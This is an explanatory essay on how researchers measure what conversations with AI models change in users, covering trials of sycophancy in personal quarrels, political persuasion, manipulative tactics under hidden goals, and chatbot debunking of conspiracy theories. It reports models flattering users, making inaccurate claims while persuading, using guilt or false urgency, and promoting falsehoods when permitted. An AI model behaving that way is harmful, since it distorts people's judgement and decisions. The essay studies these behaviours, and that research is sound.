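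The posts do fit a pattern in the less favourable studies, though there are exceptions. Self-description seems to predict a model's manner (how wordy it is, how agreeable it sounds and how it writes when it plays a character) better than its decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, recommend a rash purchase or give in to a user's opinion. Extraversion is an exception, because it is also a matter of manner, but users saw little of the extraversion that the chatbots claimed. A model that describes itself as warm will quite possibly sound warm to Maria, but its self-description is a poor guide to whether it will decide to tell her that she was partly to blame.

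## Measuring what one conversation changes

A developer who can't rely on a model's description of itself can study the people who talk to it. Suppose Maria rates how certain she is that she was right, just after her conversation, as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody can observe what she would have said without the conversation, so researchers compare groups of people.

In a randomised trial, the researcher recruits several hundred people who have had a quarrel and lets chance decide what each of them does next. Those in the treatment arm talk to the model under study, and those in the control arm do something else. Everyone then answers the same questions. The estimated effect is the difference between the two average answers:

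$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Chance matters here because people who pick a flattering model for themselves may already be surer of their case than people who don't. When a coin does the picking, the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and the luck shrinks as the groups grow. The standard error measures how much of it remains:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C}}$$

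Here *s* is the standard deviation of the answers in each arm and *n* is the number of people in each arm. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. By a rule of thumb that follows from the same formula, a trial needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 people per arm, and detecting one of a quarter takes 256.

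A study can question people only after the conversation, or both before and after it. Asking twice shows who moved and in which direction. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate their belief in a statement on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI-written message about it, and rate their belief again. They distinguish a belief switch, where the person crosses the midpoint, from a belief shift, where conviction grows or weakens. If Maria goes from 60% to 90% sure that she was right, she has shifted by 30 points without switching, and a study that counted only switches would miss the change. Wu and colleagues also found that many people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread that position. A trial should therefore check what participants thought the model was telling them.

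### Choosing the comparison

The control arm determines which question the trial answers.

| What the control group does | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| Talks to another model | Which of the two products changes people more? |
| Talks to the same model with one trait altered | What does that trait do to people? |
| Reads or hears a person's reply | Does the model change people more than human advice would? |
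| Talks to the model about something else | What does this topic add to the effect of chatting? |
| Has no conversation | Does using the model change people, compared with doing without it? |

Comparing two products helps a buyer choose between them, but it won't show which difference mattered, because the products will differ in knowledge, answer length and tone as well as in flattery. To isolate a cause, researchers alter one trait, usually by giving one model two sets of instructions. They then have to check that the instructions changed the intended trait.

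In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested whether 193 people could identify a chatbot's traits after a short chat. They instructed each of eight chatbots to be optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. People recognised optimism and pessimism 89% of the time, but only about a quarter of those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised it as submissive, apparently because its cheerful tone made it sound confident despite its instructions.

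A comparison with human advice depends on who gives it, since a sister, a friend and a stranger would all answer Maria differently. Comparing with a group that has no conversation avoids that choice, and is the only way to show whether people would have been better off without the model. However, this comparison mixes the model's effect with the effect of spending ten minutes on the problem. Having another group chat about some other topic controls for part of that.

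### A trial about real quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied something very close to Maria's situation. They began with behaviour, comparing 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advice. Their measure was the endorsement rate:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that affirm the user's action}}{\text{replies that affirm it} + \text{replies that reject it}}$$

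The models' rate on 3,027 general requests for advice was 48% above the human rate of 39%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong. They endorsed the act in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts.

The usual summary is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. The 49 seems more likely to mean percentage points than a relative increase, because it is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the 51 is a rise from 0%, which can't be expressed as a relative increase. The rates also exclude the many replies that took no clear side. For the median model, the rate on general advice is based on 885 of 3,027 replies.

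The three experiments that followed measured how such replies affect people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Readers had ruled against the original poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the readers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

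Cheng and colleagues used these two experiments to rule out other explanations. In one, they varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, they told half the participants that a person had written the reply, but an AI had written all of them, so the experiment tested the effect of a human label rather than human advice. Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed how strongly participants believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

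For the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Perceived rightness was 1.03 points higher after the sycophantic conversations (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26), a rise of about 25%. Willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75), a fall of about 10%. Both percentages are relative to the control group's average, so dividing recovers that average:

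$$\frac{1.03}{0.25} \approx 4.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.49}{0.10} = 4.9$$

People who had talked to the non-sycophantic model averaged close to the neutral midpoint of 4 on whether they had been right, while those who had talked to the sycophantic one averaged about 5.2. On repair, the averages were about 4.9 with the non-sycophantic model and 4.4 with the sycophantic one. Both groups still leaned towards making amends on average, but sycophancy weakened that inclination.

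On a scale that starts at 1, standard deviations are a better guide to the size of an effect than percentages, and they allow comparison with other studies. If each arm had 400 people, the confidence intervals imply effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on rightness and 0.25 on repair. The effect on rightness is substantial for a single conversation, while the effect on repair is small enough that a trial with 100 people per arm could easily have failed to detect it.

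The same division gives the control averages in the experiments with imagined dilemmas:

| Experiment | Rise in perceived rightness | Percentage | Implied average, control | Implied average, sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, style varied | 2.07 | 62% | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Imagined dilemma, source varied | 1.55 | 43% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 1.03 | 25% | 4.1 | 5.2 |

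The sycophantic groups' ratings were nearly the same each time. The effect is smaller in the live chat mainly because the control group rated itself higher. Perhaps people are harder to persuade of their own faults than of an imaginary person's, or perhaps the live-chat participants were less to blame than the posters on Reddit. In either case, the size of the effect depends as much on the critical model as on the flattering one.

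### The effect of a trait and the effect of a product

The live chat had no neutral arm. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, so they compared a model that endorsed the user's actions with one that disapproved of them. The trial therefore can't show how much of the 1.03-point difference came from flattery raising participants' ratings of their own rightness and how much came from criticism lowering them. If participants would have rated their rightness at 4.6 with no conversation, flattery and criticism each account for about half of the difference. If they would have rated it at 5.2, criticism accounts for all of it.

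It does establish that talking to a sycophantic model, rather than a critical one, leaves people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. But the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so the harm may come partly from that omission rather than from the praise. This matters to a developer because a model could stay friendly to Maria and still ask how her sister saw the evening.

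Cheng and colleagues' trial doesn't show how ChatGPT or any other product affects its users. Its sycophantic model was a realistic stand-in, since it endorsed users about as often as leading products did, but a product's effect depends on what people would do without it, and the trial had no group that went without a chat. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this criticism and report a trial with a no-chat group. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest a sum or how much money to share with a stranger. For each decision, participants first stated which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

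The outcome was polarisation, the gap between the average choice of people leaning one way ("up") and that of people leaning the other way ("down"):

$$\text{effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{up}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{down}})_{\text{chat}} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{up}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{down}})_{\text{no chat}}$$

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas one that merely confirmed people's leanings would widen it. The ordinary chatbot was still sycophantic by any reasonable standard, since it offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would widen the gap. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of no chat.

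This evidence suggests that sycophancy and the chatbot as a whole can have opposite effects. Extra sycophancy pushed people towards their original leaning, as it had in the quarrels, but the ordinary chatbot also supplied facts and counterarguments that outweighed its flattery. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

This is only limited reassurance for Maria. A chatbot may have information about investing that its user lacks, but all its information about the quarrel comes from her. Her case may be closer to the experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but didn't bring them any closer to the rule.

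### Which humans should the models match?

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study by Cheng and colleagues. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between the models' replies and people's intentions, and describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. But Meng argues that the highly rated online comments used as the human comparison may not resemble the way people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they flatter too (quoted at greater length in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warns that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

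Cheng and colleagues concede part of this in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They say any single human baseline is imperfect, because the right one depends on whether the user wants an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and people often expect one system to be all of these. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users tend to see AI as impartial. The result also held when they used paid online workers instead. They also agree that it is an open question whether close friends would flatter more or less than strangers.

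The objection weakens the comparison of 11 models, where the claim is that models flatter more than people do. It matters much less for the experiments, which compare two kinds of reply and would give the same result even if Maria's friends flattered her more than any chatbot does. On empathy, Cheng and colleagues point to their experiment that varied warmth and sycophancy separately. Warmth did not account for the effect on people's judgement, so a developer might be able to keep a warm tone while removing the unwarranted approval. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary printed alongside the original study, also accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement.

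### Why users' ratings can't stand in for measured change

Trials are expensive, and companies already collect ratings from their users, but these ratings are not a reliable substitute because people can prefer a model that leaves them worse off. Cheng and colleagues found that, after the live chats, participants rated the sycophantic model's replies 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. A developer who chose between the two models by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

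High ratings can't be treated as a warning of flattery either, because people don't always rate the more flattering chatbot higher. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two results can both be right. People may prefer approval to criticism, as in the quarrels, but tire of it when an already agreeable chatbot flatters them more.

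In the donation experiment by Genç and colleagues, each of 360 people chatted for three minutes with one of the eight chatbots, which asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. They then divided a virtual €10 between that charity and one they already favoured. People who had talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and considered it less competent, but they tended to give its charity more. They may have given more to relieve the bad mood it had put them in.

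This is weaker evidence than the quarrel study, since the eight personalities as a whole made no reliable difference to donations and the money wasn't real. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one raised donations at all.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the clearest case of decisions changing while ratings stay the same. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the information supported any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with a model, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's choice. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again.

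Rahman and colleagues varied two kinds of personalisation independently. With personalised style, the model matched its manner to the participant's personality. With personalised context, it tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. The recommendation and the evidence behind it stayed the same.

Personalised context raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% (42 of 120) to 59.2% (71 of 120). After adjusting for style, the researchers estimated that the odds of changing were 2.76 times as high with it. Personalised context also moved people's rankings closer to the AI model's. Personalised style had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

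Personalised context did not detectably change participants' opinions of the model on any of seven measures. Rahman and colleagues asked about the quality of its replies, whether its ranking was right, its likeability and intelligence, two kinds of trust, and willingness to use it again.

A study can fail to detect a difference simply because it is too small, so Rahman and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out an effect larger than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.4 standard deviations, six of the seven measures passed. The result for likeability was inconclusive, and likeability was, if anything, lower with personalisation. They chose the limit after collecting the data, and it is generous, so modest changes in opinion remain possible.

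Only the question that asked people directly about influence picked it up. Their sense that the model had affected their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7. They noticed the influence but were swayed anyway. A developer limited to questionnaires would do better to ask users "did this change your mind?" than "was this good?", although the answer won't show how much their views changed or whether the change was for the better.

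The effect of personalisation also depended on which outcome was measured. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and those ratings shifted towards the model's favourite by almost the same amount with personalised context (27.6 points) as without it (27.4). Personalisation may have changed the order of companies that participants ranked closely without making anyone much keener on a company. The model was told to argue for its favourite, as in trials that tell models to persuade, so the result shows how well tailored arguments can work but doesn't measure how often a model would use them unprompted.

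Ratings taken after one session also miss how people's views of an AI change later. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships and found that repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. A model's appeal can also fade with use.

### From intentions to actions

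Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to make amends, and also looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Writing an apology takes more commitment than stating an intention to make amends, but writing one in a study is still easier than apologising in person.

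The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has come closer to measuring what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to nine groups. In eight of them, people spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight groups differed in whether the model had instructions to be especially careful, whether it gave concrete recommendations, and whether it had personal information about the user. The ninth group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back to report what they had done.

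Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the model's advice. In the control group, which discussed hobbies, 59.5% also did, since GPT-4o makes suggestions even in a chat about board games. The 75.6% figure therefore does not by itself measure the model's power over people. The difference between the groups is 16 percentage points. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, a much smaller change than personalisation produced in the stock rankings.

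Even the 16-point difference should be interpreted with care, because the two groups were following different kinds of advice, such as trying a new game versus confronting a manager. Some people would have confronted their manager without any advice, so finding out how many did it because of the model would require a comparison group with the same problem and no advice.

People's stated intention to follow the advice, recorded straight after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. This is some reassurance that the intentions Cheng and colleagues measured are meaningful. But we can't infer from a fall of 0.49 points in willingness to repair a relationship how many fewer apologies people would make. Both the intention and the later report came from the same person, and someone who wants to appear consistent will make the two agree.

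Following the advice was also a poor proxy for benefiting from it. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the hobby group, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference in wellbeing. Within the advice groups, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but people in the hobby group who followed their hobby advice improved at least as much. The greater improvement among those who followed advice is therefore not good evidence that the advice worked. Participants were randomly assigned a topic but chose for themselves whether to act on the advice, and those ready to change something in their lives may already have been improving.

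Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answers they thought were expected. Some trials can avoid this by measuring an action that the researcher observes. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's decisions involved real money, so nobody had to ask participants afterwards what they had chosen. Quarrels are harder to observe, but a follow-up to the live chats could, with everyone's consent, ask the other party whether they ever received an apology.

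## Measuring belief change without confusing ability with tendency

Beliefs are easier to record than actions such as apologies, and the largest trials with language models have measured beliefs. Most of these trials come from persuasion research, in which the researcher picks a position, instructs a model to argue for it and measures how far people move towards it. An assessor of character can borrow these methods, but the results are harder to use, because a model that changes minds when instructed to may have no tendency to do so when a user asks it about her sister.

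### How researchers measure persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the same statements again. The average conversation took seven turns and nine minutes. A control group rated the statements without a persuasive conversation.

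Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two groups' final ratings with a regression that also uses the earlier ones:

$$Y_{\text{after}} = \alpha + \tau T + \beta Y_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

*T* is 1 for people who talked to the persuading model and 0 for the control group, and τ is the effect. Random assignment already makes the groups comparable, but adjusting for the earlier rating reduces noise, because most of the variation in people's final opinions existed before the trial. If the two ratings correlate at *r*, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − *r*². At a correlation of .8, a trial needs 36% as many people for the same precision.

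Researchers report such effects in percentage points, meaning points on the 100-point scale. An effect of 10 points is an average, so everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

A follow-up measures how much of the change lasts. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, which implies that the conversation had an effect of about 10 points. One month later, roughly 4 points remained, or 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

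### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, post-training (training that follows the initial training on text), instructions and information about the participant.

| Change to the model | Change in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of an August 2024 one | +3.50 |
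| Picking each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, open models | +2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic one | +2.29 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |

Larger models changed people's beliefs more, but the effect was smaller than many people had feared. The estimated effect of size is uncertain for commercial models, which also differ in post-training (+0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in how much they changed beliefs by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

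The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as the older GPT-4o.

Personal information never added more than 1 point. That fits the stock-ranking trial, where personalised context hardly changed people's ratings of the companies.

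The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than telling it to be persuasive.

A language model with web search rated 466,769 of the claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of .84). The claims were less accurate where persuasion was greater. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The newer version's claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would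 be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims themselves probably didn't persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce 25 facts in a few minutes.

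### Ability under instruction

Even the mildest instruction in these experiments told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The 10-point effect therefore measures how much GPT-4o can change opinions when told to, and is no guide to how it talks to people when nobody has asked it to persuade them.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not include a condition in which people asked the same models for an ordinary explanation of the issue. Without one, we can't tell how far the models would have moved people when not instructed to persuade, or in which direction. When instructed to persuade, the newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. The order could be different without that instruction, so a developer can't use these figures to rank the models by pushiness.

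The accuracy figures are closer to evidence about character. Models instructed to use facts were told to choose high-quality ones, and the newer GPT-4o still got more than a third of its claims wrong. Nobody asked for the errors, so they show a tendency. But the model was under pressure to persuade, and it may be more careful when it isn't.

### Counting attempts and measuring results

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure a model's conduct and its effects in the same conversations. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish propensity (how often the model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how far people's beliefs and actions change). They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, in contrast to persuasion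 through relevant facts and sound arguments.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Chance put each of them in one of three arms:

- In the first arm, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- In the second, it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also forbade deception and invented facts.
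- In the third, people had no model and turned over cards with arguments for one side.

To measure propensity, a language model read the transcripts and looked for eight tactics. These included appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The score is a simple proportion:

$$\text{propensity} = \frac{\text{replies containing at least one tactic}}{\text{all replies}}$$

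For efficacy, participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. Those who crossed the midpoint towards the model's side counted as having flipped. Those who were neutral or already leaned that way counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, a person who opposed a policy at 40 and finished at 15 would qualify, because they moved 25 points and half the distance to 0 is 20.

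In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the other experiments, they could ask to see an adviser, stake a bonus on their chosen investment, or give one up for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they were real until the researchers told them afterwards.

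Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. In the policy experiments, 174 people flipped after reading the cards and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. With the hidden goal alone, 232 flipped and 276 did not, which gives odds of 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46, or 1.83. The share who flipped rose from 31% to 46%, about one and a half times as many, so reading the odds ratio as nearly twice as many people would overstate the effect. The next table converts the policy results to percentages.

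| Public policy | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | no model | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Flipped their belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened their belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Gemini gave manipulative replies more than three times as often when it was told to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed detectably between the two groups that talked to it. A developer who judged Gemini only by how people changed would have missed most of the difference in its conduct. Participants' ratings would have helped little, because they found the model equally helpful in both groups (4.25 and 4.24 out of 5) and only slightly less balanced when it was told to manipulate.

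This doesn't prove that manipulation is useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in flipped beliefs runs from about −3 to +10 points, so a moderate effect remains possible. In the other two domains, the instruction sometimes did make a difference:

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
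| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Of these four gaps between the arms with a model, all but the one for flipped beliefs in finance are statistically significant. People's actions did not differ detectably between those arms in any domain. Akbulut and colleagues cautiously conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, and the results support that. But they counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much more the model manipulated people in the health experiments, where the instruction mattered most.

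The results for individual tactics were also mixed. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those in which it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information were more likely to. No tactic was associated with a change in what people did. These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

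The count of tactics is uncertain. The judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples, but on a harder set it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts who labelled a few of the hard cases agreed only weakly with the judge, and agreed with the ordinary raters no more often than chance would predict. The gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is large enough that it would remain even with considerable labelling error, but the 8.8% rate is only an estimate.

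The 8.8% rate also doesn't represent ordinary use, because the model in that arm still had a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues tested a model told only to help the other person decide, but language models played the participants. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% with a hidden goal and 64.5% with instructions to manipulate. The last two rates are more than double those with real people, so 1.9% may be too high as well. It is the figure closest to Gemini's own tendency, but there is no matching measure of efficacy, because no human participant talked to the model without a hidden goal.

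### Differences between domains and countries

When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened a larger share of people's beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%). But the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs, which compares the model with the cards, was highest in finance (4.76) and lowest in health (1.04). The ratios differ so much because the health cards, which Akbulut and colleagues presented as reviews from focus groups, strengthened 58% of beliefs on their own, while the finance cards, presented as analysts' opinions, strengthened only 17%.

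The model probably behaved differently as well. People in the health experiments found it more repetitive and much less knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. When given only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Someone who tested Gemini only on supplements might conclude that it is barely persuasive, the opposite of what they would conclude from testing it only on investments.

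Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, for example, Indian participants were more willing to act on their final position, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about the model than they appear. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the arms before comparing countries, so the differences could reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or revise a rating, regardless of what they have just read. The policies also differed, with farm subsidies in India and public broadcasting in the US. Finding out whether Gemini affects Indians and Britons differently would require comparing its advantage over the cards in each country. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that a result from British volunteers holds for people in India.

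### When a large change is an improvement

Neither propensity nor efficacy measures whether people end up believing something true. Research on conspiracy theories shows why that matters. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

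Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers found no significant fading after two months, whereas most of the effect on political opinions in the British experiments disappeared within a month.

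*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers deposited a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The corrected data still show belief falling by about 20% from its starting level. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

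The original team has also replicated the result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2 about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Regression to the mean would explain the small drop in the control group, because the study admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, and some of them had given an unusually high rating that day and a more typical one afterwards.

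Another experiment in *Just the Facts* comes closer to separating ability from tendency than any of the political trials. Belief fell by 10.9 points when GPT-4 was told to persuade people, 11.6 points when it was told to inform them, and only 3.8 points when it was told to persuade them without evidence or reasoning. The groups were small enough that the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so the instruction to persuade may have had some effect. But most of the reduction seems to come from relevant evidence, which a model might well offer without being told to change someone's mind. However, the model told to inform people was also told to supply counterarguments, and without that instruction it might politely agree with a user who mentions the same theory in passing.

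Other trials have extended the finding to beliefs with strong political or ethnic ties. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations that checked their specific claims lowered their confidence more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong did, and tailoring the arguments to their values made no significant difference. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a similar result for much older beliefs. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes research in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging.

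Although a 15-point shift would look alarming in a trial about voting, it is an improvement here because the theories were poorly supported and the model's arguments were sound. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker who assessed the model's claims in the 2024 study rated 99.2% of them true and the rest misleading.

Models can use the same ability to promote false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed models to argue for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. An evaluator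 could not have used the size of the belief change or users' opinions of the model to identify the conversations that misled people.

Two further results from these experiments do bear on character. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them at all. Refusal is a tendency, so a low persuasion score from a model instructed to persuade could mean either that it is unable to persuade people or that it is unwilling to try.

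### A trial of ordinary conversations

To get evidence about a model's character, an assessor would first remove the instruction to persuade and give the model no position to defend. The model would run with the settings ordinary users get. Participants would bring it everyday requests, such as checking a claim they had seen online or explaining a proposed tax. A control group would answer the same questions about their beliefs without talking to the model.

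In persuasion trials, researchers choose a direction and count movement towards it as positive. Without a chosen direction, opposite movements cancel out in the average. Suppose a model raises belief in a true claim from 50 to 65 and lowers belief in a false one from 50 to 35. The average change is zero, although people are better informed about both.

Scoring each belief against the truth solves this. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared distance between a person's stated probability *p* and the truth *t*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, so the model's effect on accuracy is the improvement among people who chatted minus the improvement among those who didn't:

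$$\text{accuracy gain} = \overline{\left[(p_{\text{before}} - t)^2 - (p_{\text{after}} - t)^2\right]}_{\text{chat}} - \overline{\left[(p_{\text{before}} - t)^2 - (p_{\text{after}} - t)^2\right]}_{\text{no chat}}$$

Squaring the distance between a person's confidence and the truth allows the score to detect flattery. Imagine people who are 70% sure of their opinions and right half the time, and a model that agrees with all of them until they are 80% sure. When they are right, their score improves from 0.09 to 0.04. When they are wrong, it worsens from 0.49 to 0.64. On average, their scores worsen by 0.05, even though the model has not argued for any position and has pushed as many people towards the truth as away from it. With unsquared distances, the gains and losses would cancel.

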